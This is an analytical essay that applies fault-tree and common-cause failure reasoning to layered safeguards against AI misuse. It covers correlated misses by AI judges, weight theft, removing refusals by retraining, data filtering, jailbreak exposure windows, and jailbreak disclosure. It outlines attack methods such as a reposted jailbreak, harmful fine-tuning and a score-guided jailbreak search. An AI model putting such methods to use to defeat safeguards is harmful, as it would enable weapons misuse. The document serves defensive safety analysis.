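Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. An agent could delete a company's database or publish a password in a single step, so developers add gates that inspect each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and four AI judges, which read the action and allow or block it. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

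| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint rate | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses, close to the invented value of 0.4. The equivalent beta factor is about 0.46, far above the 1% to 10% that the IEC checklist gives for sensors and valves.

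The two judges in the table are both Anthropic models, but the failures of judges from different companies overlapped about as much. Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on part of the test set. Its failures overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges but had no detectable overlap with those of the rules. Using a different kind of mechanism seems to have reduced overlap more than using a different supplier.

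Yang also counted the dangerous actions that three judges all missed but a fourth gate caught. Across every possible trio of judges, the totals were 86 for the rules and 22 for a fourth judge. These totals treat an action that a gate refers to a human as a miss. If a person reliably stops every referred action, the totals fall to 31 and 21. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 9.8% without such a person and 1.4% with one.

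A gate's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it would add to the stack. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any trio of judges had missed, so they did not improve the stack as a whole.

Seven joint misses are too few to prove that the rules and judges fail independently, and Yang says only that the tests detected no correlation. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a group involving cloud services, which they did not cover well. A layer like that may fail independently of a judge and still catch only about half of what the judge misses. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped more, about midway between independence and complete overlap.

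More importantly, no attacker adapted to these gates. The 1.3% is an average over actions that people or AI models had written in advance, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. If the judge still missed 10.5% of those actions, the joint rate would rise to 10.5%, and the attacker could also look for wording that fools the judge.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

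Yang converts each joint rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of cases. The formula is

n = ln(joint rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105, so

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

Two judges therefore give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. For the rules and a judge, n is about 2.1, which is above two because they failed together slightly less often than predicted.

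When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth between about 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.7 layers. Adding the rules raised this to about 2.8, but that figure is based on only two actions that got past all five gates.

The score can mislead when the layers differ greatly in quality. Yang tried a list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. Together, this list and a judge would score at least 1.8 even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports each result alongside the minimum score, which is the score that complete overlap would give. This minimum is 1 for two layers with equal miss rates.

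The number of equivalent independent layers, n, depends on the total probability of all the routes to the harm, while order counts the failures in a single route. Both are four for a stack of four independent layers. In the running example, the attacker succeeds against the stack with probability 0.0031. If a leak of the weights counts as a miss by every layer, the four layers are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, even though the order is one.

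A score of 1.3 therefore doesn't show that the judges have a single point of failure. The 29 joint misses might come from one shared misunderstanding, from several, or from actions that are hard for any judge to assess. Yang's estimates of difficulty's share of the excess ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

### From test results to a fault tree

The measured overlap gives some idea of how large J could be. Suppose refusal training and the two classifiers each fail with probability 0.1 in total and share failures as much as Yang's judges did, with a beta factor of 0.46. J then has probability 0.046 instead of the invented 0.02. With the other figures from the running example, the attacker's chance of success rises from about 31 to about 56 in 10,000.

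This is only an illustration, since Yang's judges inspect agents' actions and are unrelated to biology. Using one beta factor for all three layers also assumes that whatever defeats two of them defeats the third. If the overlap comes from difficult requests instead, the third layer should still catch some of what the other two miss.

That distinction matters less when there is an attacker. In the invented example where a fifth of requests are difficult, the two layers together let through 5% of harmful requests on average. An attacker who learns to make every request difficult gets 25% of them past both layers. If the attacker can keep trying, this is close to having a jailbreak that defeats both layers, even though they share no specific fault.

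Neither study tested a leading developer's layered safeguards, included account monitoring, or measured whether refusal training fails under the same conditions as other alignment methods. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers, but against old models and mostly ineffective layers, while Yang used much newer models but no attacker. A large company with better classifiers might have much less overlap between failures, or it might have more if it built all its classifiers from one model and one set of examples.

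Developers already test each layer of their stacks, so measuring how often the layers fail together would take little extra work. A working stack usually stops at the first layer that blocks a request, so its records don't show what the later layers would have done. In a test, the developer can send every harmful prompt through all the layers and record each decision, then do the same with the prompts that attackers develop against the complete stack. The unprotected model should receive the same prompts, so that a request it would have refused or botched anyway doesn't count as a success for the safeguards.

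## Stolen, leaked and openly released models

Sending test prompts through every layer shows how a stack performs for people who use the developer's service. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without contacting that service. The running example has so far assumed that having the weights, event W, is enough to give an attacker all the detailed help. Whether it is enough depends on which safeguards are inside the model and which only surround it.

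### Which layers survive

| Safeguard | Where it works | Once an attacker holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (I, O) | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Account monitoring and bans (M) | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Patches | Developer's servers | Don't reach the attacker's copy |
| Refusal training (R) | The weights | Remains until someone removes it |
| Filtered training data | The weights, as missing knowledge | Remains until someone supplies the knowledge |

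*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, makes much the same distinction. For moderate risks, developers of hosted models rely on identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers deploy the model. All three require the developer to control the connection between the user and the model.

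A leak is therefore a common-cause failure, like the loss of the power feed in the cellar. It removes I, O and M together, and would also remove any further layers the developer added on its servers.

Losing control of access to a model is less serious than losing its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model.

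### Getting past the refusals

An attacker with a copy of a model may not need to change it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Under these attacks, it kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

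One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked every time without modification. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes, and each worked 99.6% of the time.

FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official service, so any filters DeepSeek had there didn't stop them either. DeepSeek can still add classifiers to its service, but not to copies people have already downloaded, and the posted jailbreak will keep working on those copies.

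Retraining the copy is more thorough, because the attacker does it once and then needs no jailbreak. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* describes a test on Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers retrained the models on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then multiplied each model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it answered. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers but complies with only 10% of requests, which gives a score of 0.07. If retraining raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes about 0.67. (These figures are invented.)

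The difference between the two scores, called the safety gap, widened with model size. The larger models contained more knowledge, and without their safeguards they complied with most requests. Leaking a more capable model therefore removes more protection, even if its refusal training was just as good.

Most attackers don't have to retrain the model themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They also note that running or retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the direct risk to well-resourced groups. But this barrier protects against ordinary users only until someone publishes a version without refusals and offers a cheap way to run it.

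Attempts to make refusals harder to remove have had limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge resist only several hundred steps of harmful retraining, where each step is one small update to the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that newer defences against retraining are also vulnerable.

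*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that retraining is a weakness of hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Many companies let customers retrain hosted models, and researchers have used this to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper argues that restricting the release of weights leaves that vulnerability in place.

The objection is right about refusal training but not about the other safeguards. A customer who retrains a hosted model still sends every request through the developer's servers, where the classifiers and account monitoring can operate. Retraining makes R nearly certain, but the attack still fails unless I, O and M also occur. An attacker who retrains a downloaded copy faces no other safeguards.

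### Knowledge the model never learned

Retraining removes refusals easily because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving that knowledge out of the training data. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A looser version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

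They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the choices side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and they were no worse than the unfiltered model at unrelated subjects.

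O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. They retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the relevant biology. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the other defences, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

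Ten thousand steps is fairly inexpensive to run. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack didn't recover the knowledge, which is encouraging. But the experiment stopped at ten thousand steps, and someone planning a biological attack might well spend a hundred times as much.

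An easier way around the filter is to give the model the missing information along with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

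O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if the attacker could easily look up the information. This is a good answer for facts but a weaker one for advice, because a novice with a stack of papers may still need help to work out which method applies and why the last attempt failed.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it learned. Tse and colleagues still rate filtering among the most durable defences, but say that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. The multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy, because they test knowledge of facts related to weapons, not whether a model could guide someone through a project.

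### When a theft counts as one failure

The likelihood of W and the number of failures it takes depend on the developer's security. The US research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on the weights because they contain the results of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 20 answers of 1,000 words each would cost about 13 cents.

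The largest models' weights take up terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than copying a document. Most staff who use a model don't need to read its full weights, so the developer can let them work through an interface that doesn't allow copying. A thief would then have to get into the network, obtain the keys and avoid the alarm, which are the events N, K and A from the earlier example. If the three are independent, W has order three.

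That order applies only to the best-protected copy. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is likely to become less common. If a laptop holds a usable copy, stealing the laptop while it is unlocked is a single failure. Each extra copy adds another input to an OR gate, because the thief can choose which one to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack.

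The cut-set order also depends on who is trying to steal the model. RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each one should stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates and some insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the theft a top priority. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

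Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders, and governments that chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer could stop them. A month later, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that a three-person team from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Stealing a model takes more than breaking in, but that step did not require a government's resources.

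A developer might be able to show that an ordinary criminal could steal the model only if three separate safeguards failed. When the thief is a state, its skill is a common cause of all three failures, because a team that can find an unknown flaw in the network software can probably find others in the key storage and the alarm. A developer that excludes such attackers from its analysis hasn't shown that the failures are independent, so {W} still has order one under the FAA's burden of proof.

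However, the attacker in the running example is probably not a state, and a state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. For any other attacker, W would then require both a theft and a decision to publish or sell the weights. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly to the public. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights.

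So far, developers' commitments mostly concern goals and reporting. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing theft of its models as a goal, and in June 2026 the company proposed rules under which any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). Neither raises the order of {W}. A developer could do that by publishing where copies exist, which steps a theft requires and what evidence it has that no single person or flaw can defeat them all.

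### When the release is deliberate

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so W is not a failure. The analyst gives W a probability of 1 and counts only the remaining events in a cut set to find its order.

The earlier tree has to change first, since it assumed that holding the weights was enough. Let F be the event that further training removes the refusals from a copy. The attacker needs W and any one of F, R and J, because with no classifiers or monitoring in the way a jailbreak that defeats refusal training is enough. The top event becomes

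T = W · (F + R + J) + M · (J + R · I · O)

Suppose F has probability 0.9, which is invented but in keeping with the experiments on refusals, and leave the other invented figures unchanged.

| Model | Minimal cut sets | Lowest order | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, assuming a leak is enough | {W}, {J, M}, {R, I, O, M} | 1 | 0.31% |
| Hosted, counting the refusals that survive | {W, F}, {W, R}, {W, J}, {J, M}, {R, I, O, M} | 2 | 0.30% |
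| Open-weight | {F}, {R}, {J} | 1 | 91% |

Counting the surviving refusals raises the hosted model's lowest cut-set order from one to two, but it hardly changes the risk because the added event, the failure of those refusals, is nearly certain. The tape on the sample container has the same effect, though it reduces the risk more. A developer could correctly claim that a leak isn't a single point of failure because the model would still refuse, but would be wrong to treat those refusals as meaningful protection.

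In the open-weight row, absorption removes {J, M} and {R, I, O, M} because J and R are now each enough alone. If the developer also runs a hosted version with four layers, those layers can protect the service, but they don't lower the chance that an attacker who has the open weights succeeds.

Filtering the training data changes the open-weight row more usefully. Let G be the event that the attacker supplies the knowledge the model lacks. The cut sets become {F, G}, {R, G} and {J, G}, so the order rises to two. If G has an invented probability of 0.5 and is independent of the other events, the attacker's chance of success falls from 91% to 46%. But independence is doubtful for {F, G}, because one round of retraining could both remove the refusals and teach the missing biology. If so, the analyst should add that round as a single event, which returns the order to one.

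The 91% is the chance of getting the model to comply, and compliance is of little use if the model can't do the task. A developer can test this before release by retraining its own model to assist with harm and measuring how much help it gives. OpenAI ran this test on its open-weight gpt-oss models and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test.

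A developer can also delay making W certain. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through its service, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging is valuable because a developer can't recall weights once it has published them.

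### Choosing the least protected model

An attacker who wants dangerous help doesn't care which company's model provides it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. They may give up or attract attention, but they may also find a model that complies, so security depends heavily on the weakest capable models they can access.

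Let S be the event that the attacker gets the same help from a substitute for the chatbot, either an open-weight model or a badly protected hosted one. S belongs in a fault tree whose top event is that the attacker gets the help from any AI model, not in the chatbot's own tree. The models are inputs to an OR gate in this wider tree, so {S} is a cut set of order one.

How useful the fourth layer looks depends heavily on which tree is used. Suppose S has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of the rest.

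| Top event | Without account monitoring | With account monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets the help from this chatbot | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| The attacker gets the help from any model | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Monitoring makes the chatbot about seven times safer but reduces the attacker's overall chance of getting help by less than one percentage point. That chance would still be 50% if the chatbot were perfect.

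The usual reply is that the substitute has to be good enough. S requires both that another model can give the help and that the attacker gets past whatever protects it. If only the leading model has the ability, S can't happen yet, and protection depends entirely on the chatbot's four layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, on an index that combines 39 benchmarks. The Singapore Consensus puts the lag at several months.

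Strong safeguards on a leading model can therefore keep its newest abilities hard to misuse for some months. Governments and companies could use that time to prepare, for example by requiring firms that make DNA to check what their customers order, a measure Tse and colleagues suggest. The amount of time is uncertain because the benchmarks measure general ability, and open-weight models might catch up sooner or later than average in biology. If an older model can already give all the help a project needs, the lag does not delay that project.

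The lag also doesn't apply to badly protected hosted models, which may be as new as the well-protected ones. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, jailbreak costs differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. And thieves can shorten the lag without taking any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaked research methods could lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, and that people can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation.

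The existence of substitutes is a poor excuse for weak safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that a new open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, which is a fair judgement of a single release. But suppose two companies each have a weak model that could give the attacker the help. Each can correctly say that fixing its own model would make no difference while the other's stays weak, and if both act on that argument, neither model improves. Removing S requires the safeguards on every capable substitute to hold, so the benefit appears only when the last weak model is fixed. That may never happen with open-weight models, because the copies already in circulation can't be fixed. In that case, only a defence outside the models can reduce the harm.

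## Failures that go unnoticed and the time taken to repair them

Nobody can fix copies of a model that are already in circulation, but a developer can fix a hosted model once it knows what is wrong. Until the developer finds the fault, it has fewer working layers against an attacker than it thinks.

In the running example, the cut set {J, M} has a probability of 0.002. Once someone finds the shared jailbreak J, the cut set's conditional order drops from two to one, and an attacker with the jailbreak succeeds whenever account monitoring fails, which has a probability of 0.1. The developer sees no change, because all four layers are still running and each would still do as well on its pre-launch tests.

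A jailbreak that attackers know about and the developer doesn't is a latent failure. Monitoring can also fail unnoticed, because a broken monitor raises no alarms, and a working one may raise none in a month without attackers. The developer can check the monitor by running known jailbreaks from test accounts. If the developer tests it every week, a breakdown at a random time would stay hidden for three and a half days on average.

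### How long the path stays one failure from harm

Suppose attackers find two such jailbreaks a year, and each works for three weeks before the developer repairs it. (These figures are invented.) If the two periods don't overlap, the path has conditional order one for

2 × 21 ÷ 365 = 11.5% of the year.

The FAA usually limits the probability of a latent failure that is one step from catastrophe to 1 in 1,000, which would allow less than nine hours of undetected failure a year.

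In the running example, J had a probability of 0.02, which corresponds to about one week of exposure a year. Increasing it to 0.115 raises the attacker's overall chance of success from about 31 to about 126 in 10,000. Both figures are averages, and an attacker's actual chance is about 11 in 10,000 when no jailbreak exists and about 1,000 in 10,000 when one does.

The average also holds only if attackers start at random times. If new jailbreaks appear at random, twice a year on average, an attacker who waits six months has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who follows the forums where people post jailbreaks can prepare everything else while waiting.

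### Discovery, detection and repair

The exposure depends on how often attackers discover a jailbreak, how long the developer takes to detect it, and how long the repair then takes:

share of the year exposed = discoveries per year × (days to detect + days to repair) ÷ 365

Suppose that detection takes 18 of the 21 days and repair takes three.

| Change | Days exposed per year | Share of the year |
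|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 11.5% |
| Half as many discoveries | 21 | 5.8% |
| Half the time to detect | 24 | 6.6% |
| Half the time to repair | 39 | 10.7% |

Halving the number of discoveries always halves the exposure. Of the time taken to notice a failure and the time taken to repair it, the longer is more worth shortening, so a company that already makes repairs quickly may gain little by making them quicker.

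Developers can make discoveries of jailbreaks rarer, as the wide range in their cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests, but they probably can't prevent them altogether. CybersecAsia describes an argument by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every attack by an adversary who adapts. The argument doesn't address how long it takes to find a successful attack.

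Attackers' methods also improve. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses, so the refusals don't show which prompt came closest. The attacker then randomly distorts the text so that some versions get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. The attacker revises the attack text to raise that score while gradually removing the distortion, until the attack works on undistorted prompts. This requires only the model's replies, not access to its internal workings.

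Detection helps even before a repair is ready, because a developer that knows about a jailbreak can require proof of identity, watch accounts more closely or switch the model off.

Downloaded copies of a model's weights are never repaired, because the developer's patches don't reach them. If two jailbreaks are discovered a year, attackers would wait about six months for the first, and the copies would then stay exposed permanently.

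### A safety case with a deadline

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose hosted model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The argument allows for safeguards that weaken after launch, provided the developer notices and reacts in time.

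The evidence comes from a red team, people the developer pays to attack the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each attacker tries to get the model to answer them. This produces a curve for each attacker showing how many requests the model has fulfilled after a given time. An answer earns partial credit if it is less helpful than what the same model would give without safeguards.

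Because account bans would keep interrupting this work, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells the attackers when it would have banned them, and adds to their time the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. This handles the dependence between J and M sensibly, because a jailbreak that also avoids triggering bans adds no delay, so its danger is not underestimated.

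The next step turns effort into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the extra days needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Then

p<sub>with safeguards</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>without safeguards</sub>(r/Q)

where p is the chance of causing the harm after the given number of days. The safeguards don't lower the chance that a persistent novice eventually reaches, but they postpone it, and some novices give up first.

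For example, again using invented figures, a novice who needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day finishes in 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the total is 90. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each one who persists to the end has a 1 in 10 chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
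|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |

With safeguards, the model adds 0.04 successes a year to those that would have happened anyway, compared with 0.39 without them. The developer multiplies the added successes by the expected damage from each and checks the result against a limit it has set.

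The red team keeps working after launch, and it can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer retrains the model and classifiers on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on track to reach the limit, the developer has one month to reduce it, if necessary by restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves about two months for detection. A small group could keep a jailbreak secret for longer than that, although it would then help fewer people.

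Some of the other assumptions could more easily fail. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but a widely shared one might attract more. The risk model also assumes that novices gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. That is plausible for someone who can't tell what to ask until the previous experiment has failed. But an attacker who expects a repair within days has good reason to collect as many answers as possible before then, because they will still have those answers after the repair.

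Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they leave those cases unsolved. They also say that their model is a toy one with highly uncertain parameters. The argument's weakest evidence may be for its claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which rests partly on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Someone who steals the weights removes the safeguards, so {W} needs its own safety case.

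### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

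Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and the order came after Anthropic had not immediately fixed the jailbreak and disabled access. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It objected that recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases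 across the industry.

Anthropic's later tests supported its view. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also says it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. By its account, the Amazon technique got into that margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. If so, this was not event J, which requires the attacker to get past the layers and obtain the harmful help itself.

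Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Public access returned on July 1. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* calls this a fragile truce.

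Fable 5 was exposed for three days, from launch to suspension. If it had stayed online until July 1, the exposure could have reached 22 days, close to the three weeks in the example above. Switching a model off ends the exposure before anyone has a repair, but it also cuts off every user, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access. A developer that restricts only the affected ability, or only unverified accounts, could get much of the benefit with less disruption.

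Another company's researchers detected the failure. This is a success for outside testing, but it is little evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would have found a criminal using the same method. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If it then deletes the data, it can't trace the earliest uses of a jailbreak that has stayed hidden for longer.

At a 99% block rate, if attempts succeeded independently, an attacker using the reported technique would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, although Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles the next one. In the exposure calculation, the repair ends one period of exposure, but it reduces the number of future periods only if it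 also stops related attacks.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers learn of jailbreaks sooner if the people who find them can report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they often can't. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, at the company's address for safety problems. The message described a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

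Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no way to describe the method and no assurance that anyone will act. After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, though it doesn't pay researchers.

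Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the repair lets attackers use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept a limited embargo but object to indefinite ones. An agreement may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, in which case the first company's repair protects only its own users.

Developers can partly remedy this by warning each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. Its later *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Sharing helps only after one member has learned of a jailbreak, and outsiders can't tell how quickly the others act on it.

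Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to repair. These figures would supply everything required for the exposure calculation except the time before anyone reports a jailbreak. Developers could also use this record of past performance in a safety case, in place of the arbitrary figure of one month.

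### What the severity grades measure

The argument over Fable 5 was largely about severity, and the industry had no agreed scale for it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the sum gives a minimum level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak can't be repaired soon or combines dangerously with another open finding.

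Other schemes use similar criteria. CNAS proposed one for the US government, and 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, sets out another in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme in November 2026 modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws.

| Scheme | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability gained beyond existing tools; range of tasks; effort needed to mount an attack; ease of obtaining the method |
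| CNAS | Range of requests; single answers, conversations or long agent tasks; danger of the content; number of people who can obtain or reproduce it |
| 0DIN | Number of models and companies affected; flexibility across subjects; danger of the output |
| Frontier Model Forum | Ability gained; scope; ease of deployment |

The number of layers that a jailbreak defeats is not one of these criteria, though the grades reflect it indirectly, since a method that the classifiers still block gives the attacker nothing. Two jailbreaks can get the same grade but leave very different protection. Suppose both extract the same biological help with the same effort, but account monitoring detects one within an hour and never detects the other. The first leaves a conditional order of one, because account monitoring would also have to fail, and it works well against that jailbreak. The second leaves an order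 of zero, because no other layer has to fail.

A partial bypass creates the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher finds a method that reliably defeats refusal training, but both classifiers stop it. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds no ability gets CJS-0 and isn't scored further. But R has happened, so {R, I, O, M} now has a conditional order of three. If other researchers later report equally harmless-looking ways past each classifier, the developer could have three CJS-0 findings and only monitoring left. The rule about combined findings covers this case only if somebody compares the reports.

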